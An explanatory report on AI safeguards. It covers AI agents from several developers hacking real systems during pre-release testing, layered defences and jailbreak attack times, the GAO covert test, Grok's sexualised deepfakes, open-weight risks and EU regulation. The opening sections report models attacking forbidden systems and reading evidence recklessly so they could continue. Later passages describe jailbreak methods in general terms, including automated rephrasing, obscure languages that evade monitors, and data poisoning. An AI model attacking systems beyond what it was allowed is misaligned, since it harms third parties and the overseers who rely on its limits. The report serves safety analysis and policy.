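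In between, OpenAI added updates on 28 and 29 July. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted one of these updates with the 23 pages Hugging Face had published about the same events. OpenAI was still investigating and had other affected services to notify, which justifies some caution. But it could probably have mentioned the May warning by then, unless the investigators hadn't yet found it.

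OpenAI also let outsiders examine the incident. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis on the same day as the company's full report. But OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The missed warning in May and OpenAI's discovery of the break-in both fell outside those dates, so readers still depended mainly on OpenAI to learn how well it had monitored its own models.

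OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 test runs for similar cases, as described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models had been told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it open. Anthropic concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models apparently believed everything was simulated. It was also somewhat encouraged that its newest model had stopped once it realised a target was real.

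Anthropic later withdrew much of this explanation. After closer study, it concluded that the models had been reckless and interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. When researchers reran the newest model from points in the same incident, it usually carried on attacking, so the encouraging behaviour may have been luck. The first search had also missed some runs with internet access, which contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

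The dates and list of known victims in an early notice are therefore more reliable than its explanation of the cause, though even the list may be incomplete. Publishing early and correcting the record openly, as Anthropic did, is better than waiting to be sure of the cause, which would leave victims exposed for weeks. Still, Anthropic's first notice would have been more accurate if it had left the cause open.

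Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that, by the end of August, Meta had also said its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Meta and Anthropic both made their disclosures only after OpenAI had made its own.

The incidents also showed that a system card can't include problems its developer hasn't yet found. The January case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic didn't find it until August, long after customers had the finished model. OpenAI's card for Astra reports a similar late discovery about an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face incident, Sol, running without its usual safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on forbidden systems in 55.4% of the hardest cases, while Astra never did. Customers were already using Sol before that test existed. Anthropic now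 plans to publish what it learns about its models' behaviour regularly, outside the system cards, with set criteria for what it reports and when.

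## How well do the layers hold when someone attacks all of them?

System cards often report a separate score for each safeguard. For example, GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3% of biology jailbreaks in tests without ChatGPT's classifiers. An attacker has to get past every layer, so the protection depends on how often all of them miss the same attack.

Suppose that a system has three layers, and each misses 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, the probability that all three miss the same attack is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Now suppose that 5% of attacks exploit a weakness that all three layers share. Each layer still misses 10% overall, so it must miss about 5.3% of the remaining attacks. If those misses are independent, the share of attacks that get through is:

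0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5.01%

That is about fifty times as many as before, although a test of any single layer would give the same score in both cases.

| Layers in place | Attacks that get through if misses are independent | Attacks that get through if 5% beat every layer |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% |
| Two | 1% | 5.3% |
| Three | 0.1% | 5.0% |

When the layers share a weakness, the third layer stops only about one in twenty of the attacks that reach it. A fourth layer of the same kind would add almost nothing. The developer would do better to replace one layer with a check that uses different information, such as the account's history.

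### Do real layers fail together?

A developer could measure how well the layers hold by running the same attacks against each layer alone and then against all of them. Anthropic came fairly close to this test in 2025, when it replayed attackers' prompts and found that 2% succeeded against one classifier and 0.5% against two. So about a quarter of the prompts that got past the first classifier also got past the second. To tell how much of that overlap came from a shared weakness, a developer would also need to know how often the second classifier alone missed the replayed prompts.

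Universal jailbreaks are a stronger sign that layers fail together. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, UK AISI reported that it had found one for every system it had tested. These jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. If the layers failed independently, the classifiers would still block most questions that a jailbreak got past the safety training. Some of the systems were weakly defended, though, so the finding is weaker evidence about systems with several strong layers.

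Layers can share a weakness. For example, if a user and a model converse in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand, the checks on both the request and the answer may fail. UK AISI gives this as a way a more capable model could be easier to attack.

Attackers also look for weaknesses that the layers share. Someone who keeps rewording a prompt until the model answers is searching for a wording that passes every layer. The 5% in the example could therefore be much higher for a skilled attacker than for a random sample of harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues attribute gaps in the evidence about safeguards partly to the pace of development, which makes it hard to test safeguards under realistic conditions before the next model comes out.

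### A thousand attempts

Even a system that lets through only 0.1% of attacks can fail against someone persistent. The probability of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and in 3,000 it is about 95%. A program can make that many attempts quickly. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how UK AISI's red team asked a chatbot how to make a lethal mixture. When it refused, they used software to send it thousands of prompts, and eventually got a list of materials and step-by-step instructions.

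Bengio and colleagues collected developers' own figures on prompt injection, which they describe as giving a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards. The success rate had been falling slightly, but attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time. If the tries were independent, each had about a 7% chance of success.

Bans and rate limits reduce the number of attempts an attacker can make. If the developer closes any account after ten attempted attacks, making 1,000 attempts takes 100 accounts. At a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, each account gives the attacker about a 1% chance. A limit of 50 requests a day, without a ban, would spread the 1,000 attempts over 20 days and give investigators more time to notice them.

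The same ban is much less useful if the layers share a weakness. If each attempt then has a 5% chance of success, an attacker has a 40% chance of succeeding before the developer closes the first account. Bans also work only if the developer notices the failed attempts and recognises the same person in a new account. OpenAI, for example, missed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account.

### The US government's covert test

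In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested whether ordinary chatbots would help plan a terrorist attack. Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, had requested the study. GAO released its report (GAO-27-108814), dated 16 October, on 18 November.

For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GAO chose ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most-used platforms as of April according to usage statistics. After discussions with experts, it chose two scenarios: a homemade bomb intended to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic harm. GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and labelled them A to D, so readers can't match a result to a company.

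Testers took less than 12 hours on each of the four platforms to obtain information that GAO considered feasible to use in an attack. Their requests triggered safeguards on every platform, which included refusing requests, removing information and suspending accounts, but the testers got past them every time with common techniques.

GAO couldn't test the plans by carrying them out, so it asked experts which parts it could check safely. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the experts included a bomb squad commander from a large city's fire department. GAO then relied on research, surveillance and interviews. Such checks can establish that a target exists and that the instructions make technical sense, but not that an inexperienced person could follow them.

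According to ABC News, GAO ran the test once on each platform. Four successes out of four sounds conclusive, but the number is small. If every platform had the same probability p of giving in to a tester within that time, the lowest value reasonably compatible with four successes comes from:

p⁴ = 0.05, so p ≈ 47%

The true success rate could therefore be as low as about half, at 95% confidence, which would still be alarming for attacks on this scale. GAO didn't name the companies, but even if it had, the results couldn't show which had the best safeguards, because each platform had only one run and the platforms didn't all get the same task.

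Because the test was covert, it covered more of the safeguards than most red teaming does. A developer may exempt invited testers from bans, but GAO's testers faced account suspensions as well as refusals. The result suggests that enforcement does not reliably catch what the model and its filters miss, at least within a few hours. GAO withheld the details of the models it used, so it is unclear how far the result applies to each company's best-protected product.

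### What the companies replied

The GAO report's appendices include comments from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok. According to ABC News' summary, the companies told GAO that they continually test their systems, update and expand their safeguards, and use multiple layers of security to catch wrongdoing. All four had taken steps since the spring to improve their models and safeguards.

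The improvements may well be real. Anthropic, for example, launched Claude Fable 5 with its broad new classifiers after the GAO test. But multiple layers are a weak answer to a test in which investigators set off safeguards on every platform and got past them all. A better answer would be to repeat the test on current products and publish how long it took.

Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, acknowledged that the companies are concerned about misuse and are still researching it. But he concluded that the technology "can be dangerous" in its current state and called its misuse a growing risk to the country.

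### Did the chatbots add anything?

In the online summary of *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO acknowledged that the information "wasn't new" but found it worrying that the platforms assembled this information into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months.

Testing that claim would require a human uplift trial, and GAO's summary doesn't include a measured time for people doing the same work without AI. Without that comparison, GAO's test is good evidence that the safeguards failed but much weaker evidence of how much danger the failure adds. The testers' skill also matters, as GAO noted that the time needed could vary with the user's experience.

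UK AISI made this kind of comparison for biology by asking people without a scientific background to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with those who had only the internet. The 95% confidence interval is 2.8 to 7.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Odds differ from probabilities, so if 10% of the internet-only group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of about 34%, not 47%.

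Applying that figure to GAO's scenarios would be a mistake. Writing a virology protocol takes specialised knowledge that a novice would struggle to find and understand, so a model can help a lot. A plan to attack a public place may depend more on willingness and practical skill. ABC News mentions that an AI company disclosed in September that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help.

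Still, an attacker who has to spend weeks researching public facts has more chances to lose interest, make a mistake or attract attention. If GAO is right about the speed, the chatbots gave meaningful help without revealing anything secret.

### How long an attack takes

UK AISI's figures show more clearly than GAO's how safeguards have changed, because they measure how much expert effort a successful attack takes. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The institute's experts searched each for a universal jailbreak that would get it to answer questions about biological misuse. They broke the earlier system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the later system's safeguards took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as much effort, and required an unpublished jailbreak. The institute expects a novice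 would need far longer.

UK AISI credits much of this progress to additional layers, including deliberative alignment, Anthropic's classifiers, and more work on finding and fixing universal jailbreaks. But the institute compared only two systems, and it chose one of the most heavily defended subjects. It often finds jailbreaks much more easily outside biology. GAO's scenarios were outside biology, which may help explain why common techniques were enough for its testers.

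Models from different developers also vary widely in how long they resist attack. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the head of UK AISI's red team said that his team took about 30 minutes to jailbreak the latest models from some developers and about five hours for those from others. He said that some requests outside the best-defended areas took about ten minutes. He also pointed out that a model can look robust in its system card and still produce toxic output for users on the day of its release, because the system card results and the toxic output involve different kinds of request.

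More recent results are consistent with this. In May 2026, The Star reported that the red team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. In June it took a few hours to find a method that worked on single questions to Claude Fable 5. These times aren't strictly comparable because the tasks and the standard of success differ, but both are much longer than the 10 minutes in the earlier biology test.

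FAR.AI measured the effort in dollars instead of hours. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how it tried in July 2026 to jailbreak four models, under identical conditions, into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts, though another team might have got further with different attacks or by a different standard.

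More capable models don't automatically have better safeguards. UK AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.097), with scores accounting for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. UK AISI concluded that the most important factor was how much effort developers put into building, testing and deploying their defences.

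Some subjects are easier to defend than others. Few people have a harmless need for detailed help with a dangerous virus, so a developer can block many such requests without annoying many customers. Hacking is harder to separate from ordinary security work. Some classifiers also cover only one kind of harm. Even within defended subjects, UK AISI found malicious requests that systems answered without a jailbreak.

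### Why a costlier attack still matters

A system can become much harder to attack without becoming secure. Seven hours of expert work is a serious obstacle for a bored teenager but a trivial one for an intelligence service. Safeguards may therefore sharply reduce the number of people who can get dangerous help, even though the most capable attackers still succeed.

The cost of an attack also depends on whether others can reuse it. Suppose an expert's time is worth $200 an hour, so finding a jailbreak that takes seven hours costs $1,400. If the expert publishes it and 1,000 people use it before the developer blocks it, the cost is $1.40 per person. If only ten people use it before then, the cost is $140 each. Finding and fixing jailbreaks quickly can therefore matter as much as making them hard to discover.

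Bengio and colleagues report some evidence that getting around safeguards is becoming easier relative to building and maintaining them. Their example is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a model's training data to make it misbehave in response to particular prompts. As few as 250 documents can be enough. Data poisoning is a different attack from a jailbreak, so this doesn't contradict UK AISI's figures, but it shows that an attacker who finds one method too difficult may try another.

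UK AISI argues for safeguards because they can delay misuse. The cost of building a model with a given ability has historically fallen quickly, so a dangerous ability that only one or two companies have today will later reach many more developers, some of them careless. Strong safeguards on the leading models can create what the institute calls an "adaptation buffer", a period when defenders know about an ability but most attackers can't yet use it cheaply. During that time, software companies can patch their products and governments can prepare.

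Defenders probably have little time to prepare before open-weight models match the leading closed ones. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind, and the gap had been shrinking. A year is a reasonable time for fixing known software flaws, but it is short for preparing hospitals and laboratories for new biological threats.

### The same model through a different door

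Protection also depends on how a person reaches the model, because the same model may have different safeguards around it outside the developer's app. UK AISI warns that interfaces that lack some of the usual safeguards, or that let customers fine-tune a model, can create weaknesses that are difficult to fix.

A business using the developer interface (the API) can leave out the safety instructions that Anthropic adds in its own app, and account-level detection may be weaker there. Rate limits are also harder to set, because a limit of 1,000 requests a day that few app users would notice could stop a business's product from working. The 1,000 attempts in the earlier calculation could easily go unnoticed in a business's normal traffic.

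A test of the app therefore can't show how well the API resists the same attack, or vice versa. Developers could publish separate attack times for the app and the API, and list the safeguards that were active in each. A business could then see which safeguards it had to supply itself.

Models with downloadable weights have the least protection, and the developer can't patch a weakness in copies that other people already have. UK AISI's experts broke through the safeguards of open-weight models much faster than those of well-defended closed models. But they broke through some closed models' safeguards about as fast, so a developer that keeps its weights private hasn't necessarily made good use of the extra layers this allows.

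## What happens when part of the package is missing?

A developer that runs its model on its own servers can choose to build every safeguard described so far. xAI had that choice in late December 2025, when people on the social network X began using its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs. Developers that publish a model's weights have fewer options, because several safeguards stop working once other people have a copy.

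### Grok's image editing on X

X users could ask Grok's account to alter a photo of a real person, and Grok posted the result publicly. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) describes a flood of requests to remove people's clothes, put them in bikinis and pose them sexually.

xAI's acceptable use policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people and any sexualisation of children, but xAI seems to have had little in place to enforce it. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. A court complaint alleges that xAI lacked "industry-standard guardrails". Whatever refusal training or filters Grok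 had, they let through plain requests to undress a stranger, without a jailbreak.

Estimates of the scale differ because they measure different things. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, separately estimated that Grok had publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. Truthdig's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI* gives CCDH's broader figure of 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, including 23,000 of children. That averages about 190 images a minute, with one of a child every 41 seconds. At the peak, people used Grok to undress others thousands of times an hour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026).

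AI Forensics, a nonprofit, looked at a smaller sample of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok around the new year. Computer Weekly reported that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those showed people who appeared to be women. "Sexualised" and "minimal attire" can both describe legal images, so none of these figures is a count of crimes. The estimate for children is the most serious, and Vergnolle treats those images as child sexual abuse material.

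### Punishment first, prevention later

X first responded in early January by warning, through its safety account, that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would be treated like someone who had uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 9 January, X limited image editing to paying users. Futurism pointed out that those users could still undress people in images, and that Grok's web version still made graphic images for free, some apparently of children. X did not say until around 15 January that it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of real people.

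Later checks found that the new measures blocked the more obvious requests but could be bypassed with creative prompting, and that Grok still undressed men, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026). Reuters found that Grok would make sexualised images even when the user said the subject had not consented. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) repeated that finding in October but gave no date for the test, so the article is weak evidence of how Grok behaved by then.

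In June, WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) reported on images and videos that users had made with Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator, and left publicly visible. Some showed celebrities performing sex acts, and others showed celebrities and at least one politician held captive by a giant man. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that xAI removed the links WIRED had found. The material was public and on xAI's own service, so the company could have searched for it before WIRED did.

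Threatening to punish Grok's users could not replace a filter. Bans are a reasonable defence against fraud, because a fraudster who gets a convincing email from a chatbot still has to send it and find a victim, which leaves time to step in. Grok's output was harmful in itself and public within moments. Anyone who saw it could save a copy, which would remain even if the requester's account was closed.

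There were also too many images for human reviewers to check. Three people working eight-hour days, at one minute per image, would review 1,440 images a day, about 0.5% of the daily average in CCDH's estimate. X has other moderators, and software can find such images much faster. But software that can recognise one of these images after Grok posts it could usually have recognised it beforehand and stopped the post.

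Removed images can also leave traces in search results. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), an audit of sexual deepfakes of members of the European Parliament, searched for all 720 members' names on 200 websites. For 26 members, search engines still listed pages from domains that no longer existed. These were not Grok images, but victims of Grok deepfakes face the same problem. The audit also criticises EU rules for relying on victims to find and report the images. The United States and the United Kingdom now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours. That is far better than no deadline, but at Grok's average rate users would have made another 545,000 images in that time.

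The threat may have deterred some people, and limiting the tool to subscribers gave X payment details that could help identify offenders. But for a while, paying subscribers could still use the tool to digitally undress strangers.

### What the authorities looked at

Several authorities opened cases in the first weeks of 2026, each limited by the law it enforces.

| Authority | Main question | Part of the package |
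|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator | Did X assess the risk of illegal content, keep users from seeing it and take it down quickly? | Assessment before a change, and removal afterwards |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | Did X and xAI use personal data lawfully and build in safeguards against harmful images? | Training and screening |
| European Commission | Did X assess and reduce the risks of adding Grok to its service? | Assessment, disclosure and safeguards on the platform |
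| California's attorney general | Did xAI break the law by producing the images? | The model's output |

Ofcom acted first, contacting X on 5 January, setting a deadline of 9 January for an explanation and opening a formal investigation on 12 January. The duties listed in Ofcom (2026) include updating a risk assessment before making a significant change to a service, which is close to pre-release testing. A tester with a photo of a consenting colleague would probably have found the problem in minutes.

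The UK's Online Safety Act mostly covers services on which users share content with each other, so Ofcom could examine only how images spread on X. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. The Information Commissioner's case covers both xAI and X, including safeguards against generating the images. On 6 February it also became a crime in the UK to create or request such an image, which puts the liability on the user.

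As of its latest update, on 14 October, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional decision. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that the regulator had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It had found that some accounts without verified ages could reach pornography behind X's age gates, a fault that X fixed immediately and that had no direct connection with the reports about Grok. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, and promised another update before the end of the year.

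The European Commission opened its case against X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The case was still pending on 3 December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk, although X had built it into the service. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, and so belonged in the reports. If the Commission disagrees, a platform could leave its riskiest feature out of its risk assessment.

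California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into xAI in January and demanded that it stop producing and distributing the images. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked access, which stopped every legitimate use along with the harm. Indonesia has since lifted its ban. French prosecutors suspected that Elon Musk had encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites.

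### The EU's ban on nudification apps

The Digital Services Act can cover Grok inside X but not a separate app whose only purpose is to undress people, as Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* explained. After the outrage over Grok, EU negotiators agreed in May on a ban that covers such apps, as Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* reported. The ban became part of the EU's AI Act and has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

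The new AI Act ban covers AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the ban applies to a provider, the company that puts the system on the market, if the system is built to make such material, or if it can foreseeably and repeatedly do so "without requiring significant technical modification" and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A person or business using the system breaks the ban only by using it to make such material. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

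The second case fits Grok's failure closely, because the missing safeguard is part of the offence. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists example safeguards that cover most of the package: cleaned training data, refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, usage restrictions, abuse detection and a way for people to report images. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely, so the standard should rise as the best companies improve. The regulation also allows for red teaming where national law permits it, because a tester who gets a model to produce an image of child abuse might otherwise be committing a crime.

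For adults, though, the ban prompted by the scandal excludes realistic pictures of partly undressed people if no intimate parts are visible. Exposed buttocks and breasts count as intimate parts, so the ban would cover some of the Grok images, but many pictures of women in ordinary bikinis would probably fall outside it. A company could comply fully and still let users humiliate people in much the same way as they did in January.

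Enforcement has barely begun. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) cites research commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament, which found that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU on the day the ban took effect. The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU. It is too early to judge the law, and the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). But a large fine does little to deter an offshore operator that nobody can find. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are preventing the spread of these tools. This may prove more useful, since app stores and advertisers are much easier to locate.

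Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models too. The present wording clearly covers someone who alters a downloaded image model and offers it as a nudification service, but it may not cover the original developer if the alteration was significant. The regulation also makes a provider's duties regarding later misuse depend on how it released the system, and gives open-source releases as an example.

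### Which safeguards survive publication

X could restrict Grok within days because xAI ran the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control, but publication affects each part of the package differently.

| Part of the package | After the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Safety training | Comes with the model, but anyone can fine-tune it away |
| Live screening | The developer can supply a classifier, but users can leave it out |
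| Pre-release testing | Stays useful if the testers also tried altered copies, though a bad result found later can't bring the model back |
| Risk disclosure | Survives, and outsiders can check it against the same weights |
| Enforcement | There is no account to ban, and a licence binds only people the developer can find and sue |

Open release improves only one part of the package, disclosure. A researcher who doubts a refusal rate in an open model's system card can download the model and measure the rate. Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can test Fable 5 or Astra as freely.

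Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, because large models need expensive hardware. The host can screen requests and ban customers, which restores some protection against casual misuse. An attacker who wants to avoid the screening can rent or buy a machine to run the model. For some models this costs little. OpenAI designed the smaller of its two gpt-oss models to run in 16 gigabytes of memory, which many home computers have, and the larger one to run on a single data-centre chip.

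A dangerous flaw in a closed model does harm until somebody notices and fixes it, but a flaw in an open model can also keep doing harm until the model is too outdated to be worth misusing. The developer of an open model therefore has to get more right before release, and there are two main ways to try.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A little fine-tuning can undo safety training, but undoing it can't reveal dangerous material that the model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this for biological weapons by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and others on unfiltered data.

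Like Anthropic's classifiers, their filter had two stages to save compute. It first used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents, and a small language model then checked only those documents to determine which to remove. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training. The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

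They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the missing subject, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of text. The filtered models resisted this substantially, more than ten times as much as models protected by safety methods applied after pre-training. At about three-quarters of a word per token, 300 million tokens would fill more than 2,000 long books. An attacker would have to collect that much relevant text and know how to train on it, which is a real obstacle for a novice but a modest one for a well-funded laboratory.

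The main weakness of filtering is that the models could still use dangerous information given to them in the prompt. A filtered model connected to a search engine could look up what it had never learned. Filtering therefore helps less when the information is easy to find online. The models were also small, and *Deep Ignorance* can't show whether a much more capable one would work out some of the missing knowledge from the chemistry and biology left in its training data.

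Hacking is harder to filter. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the filtering removed 9.5 of the 57.5 points the new model would otherwise have gained, or about a sixth.

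The measure doubled the share of failed tasks, from 9.5% to 19%. But a developer who removes tutorials on breaking into networks can still end up with a model that understands networks and software very well, because customers want one for ordinary programming. Weapons biology is a smaller and more separate body of knowledge. The model also still completed 81% of the tasks, and someone who downloads the weights could raise that figure by training it on the missing material.

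Image models could use the same approach. A model trained without nude images should be worse at digitally undressing people. A developer that permits adult nudity in the training data could at least exclude pictures of children, to make it harder for the model to combine the two.

### Testing a copy that somebody has misused

The other substitute is to attack the model before release and measure the result. OpenAI did this in 2025 for its open-weight gpt-oss models, using a method called malicious fine-tuning. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

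The researchers first trained the larger model, which has about 117 billion parameters, to stop refusing harmful requests. They then tried to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating a threat and gave the model a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system to find hidden text.

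Even after this training, the model did worse overall than OpenAI's o3, which was below the company's High threshold in both subjects. It was slightly better at biology than the open-weight models already available for download, but not by enough to advance the frontier substantially. OpenAI had also filtered some hazardous biological material from the training data. Outside experts reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked as most urgent, and then released the models in August 2025.

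This is a much better test for an open model than a refusal rate, which measures a safeguard that an attacker will remove. OpenAI's staff are also better at fine-tuning than nearly any criminal. But they had limited time, and people who download the weights can keep trying for years, with training methods and tools that did not exist in 2025. The test therefore gives a good estimate of the danger at release but a poorer one of the danger later.

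OpenAI kept o3 on its own servers, where it could screen requests and close accounts. An open model that only equalled o3 would have been easier to misuse, so "no more capable than o3" is reassuring mainly because o3 was itself below the threshold. GPT-6 Astra is above that threshold. If OpenAI applied the same test to a model like that, it could hardly publish the weights, because its framework requires safeguards that a downloaded copy would not keep.

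### Is open release worth the risk?

Some of the best arguments for open weights come from problems with closed models. British hospitals and companies lost access to Claude Fable 5 overnight because of an American order, and no government can withdraw a model that a hospital already holds. Customers who disliked Anthropic's 30-day retention rule could run an open model without sending their data to anyone. If a closed model's classifiers keep blocking a security team, the team can use an open model without applying for vetted access. Much safety research also depends on open weights, including the discovery that refusals depend heavily on the first few words of an answer. If only three or four companies hold the most capable models, those companies decide who may use them and for what.

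Supporters add that a release should be judged by how much it adds to what people can already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) make this marginal-risk argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. For several kinds of misuse, they found too little research to tell whether open models increased the risk beyond that from existing technology. They were right to ask for this comparison, because a model that repeats textbook information adds little danger, however freely it circulates.

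The argument gets weaker when each developer compares its model only with the last open release. If ten successive releases are each 5% more capable than the one before, each increase looks marginal, but the tenth model is 63% more capable than the one they all started from. OpenAI's test partly avoided this problem by also using a fixed threshold. A single step can also be large. Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking score was 48 points above its predecessor's, even after filtering.

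The hardest objection to answer is that publishing a model's weights is irreversible. The developer of a closed model can correct a mistake, as Anthropic did when it loosened classifiers that blocked too much biology content, but a developer that has published the weights can only warn people. That risk is tolerable if the model stays well below the dangerous thresholds even after malicious fine-tuning, as gpt-oss seems to have done. It is not worth taking with a model whose hacking ability already worries its developer.

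A delay between offering a model to customers and publishing its weights would help. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro to customers on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). During those 12 days, it could still have changed or withdrawn the model. That is enough time to notice a crude problem such as Grok's, which thousands of users found at once. But OpenAI's experts needed more than a day to build one browser attack with Astra, and finding out what a patient attacker could do with a new model would take months.

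## What do laws require, and what have regulators done?

Nearly every safeguard described so far began as company policy, which the company can rewrite. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have since turned some of them into legal duties for the largest developers. Britain still relies on cooperation, and China checks chatbots before the public can use them. The US federal government has mostly used voluntary pledges and older laws, such as the export controls that took Claude Fable 5 off the market for 19 days.

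Under the EU's ban on nudification apps, the lack of a safeguard is part of the offence. Most rules for the most capable models are looser. They require a developer to assess its models' risks, write down how it will handle them and report what goes wrong, but they largely let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

### The EU's duties for advanced models

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. All providers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). These duties do little to prevent misuse. The Act's safety duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

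Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must test it, including by red teaming, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act doesn't mention refusal training, classifiers or account bans. A provider can choose its own safeguards as long as it can show that they deal with the risk.

A Code of Practice from July 2025 fills in the details. Signing it is optional, and Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that a provider can comply in another way. The Code's safety chapter calls for three kinds of document. The first is a framework much like the companies' own, which defines risk levels in advance and justifies treating a given level as acceptable. The second is a model report, which goes to the Commission's AI Office around the time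 of release and explains what the provider tested, what it found and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The third is an incident report, due within two days if a model helps cause serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

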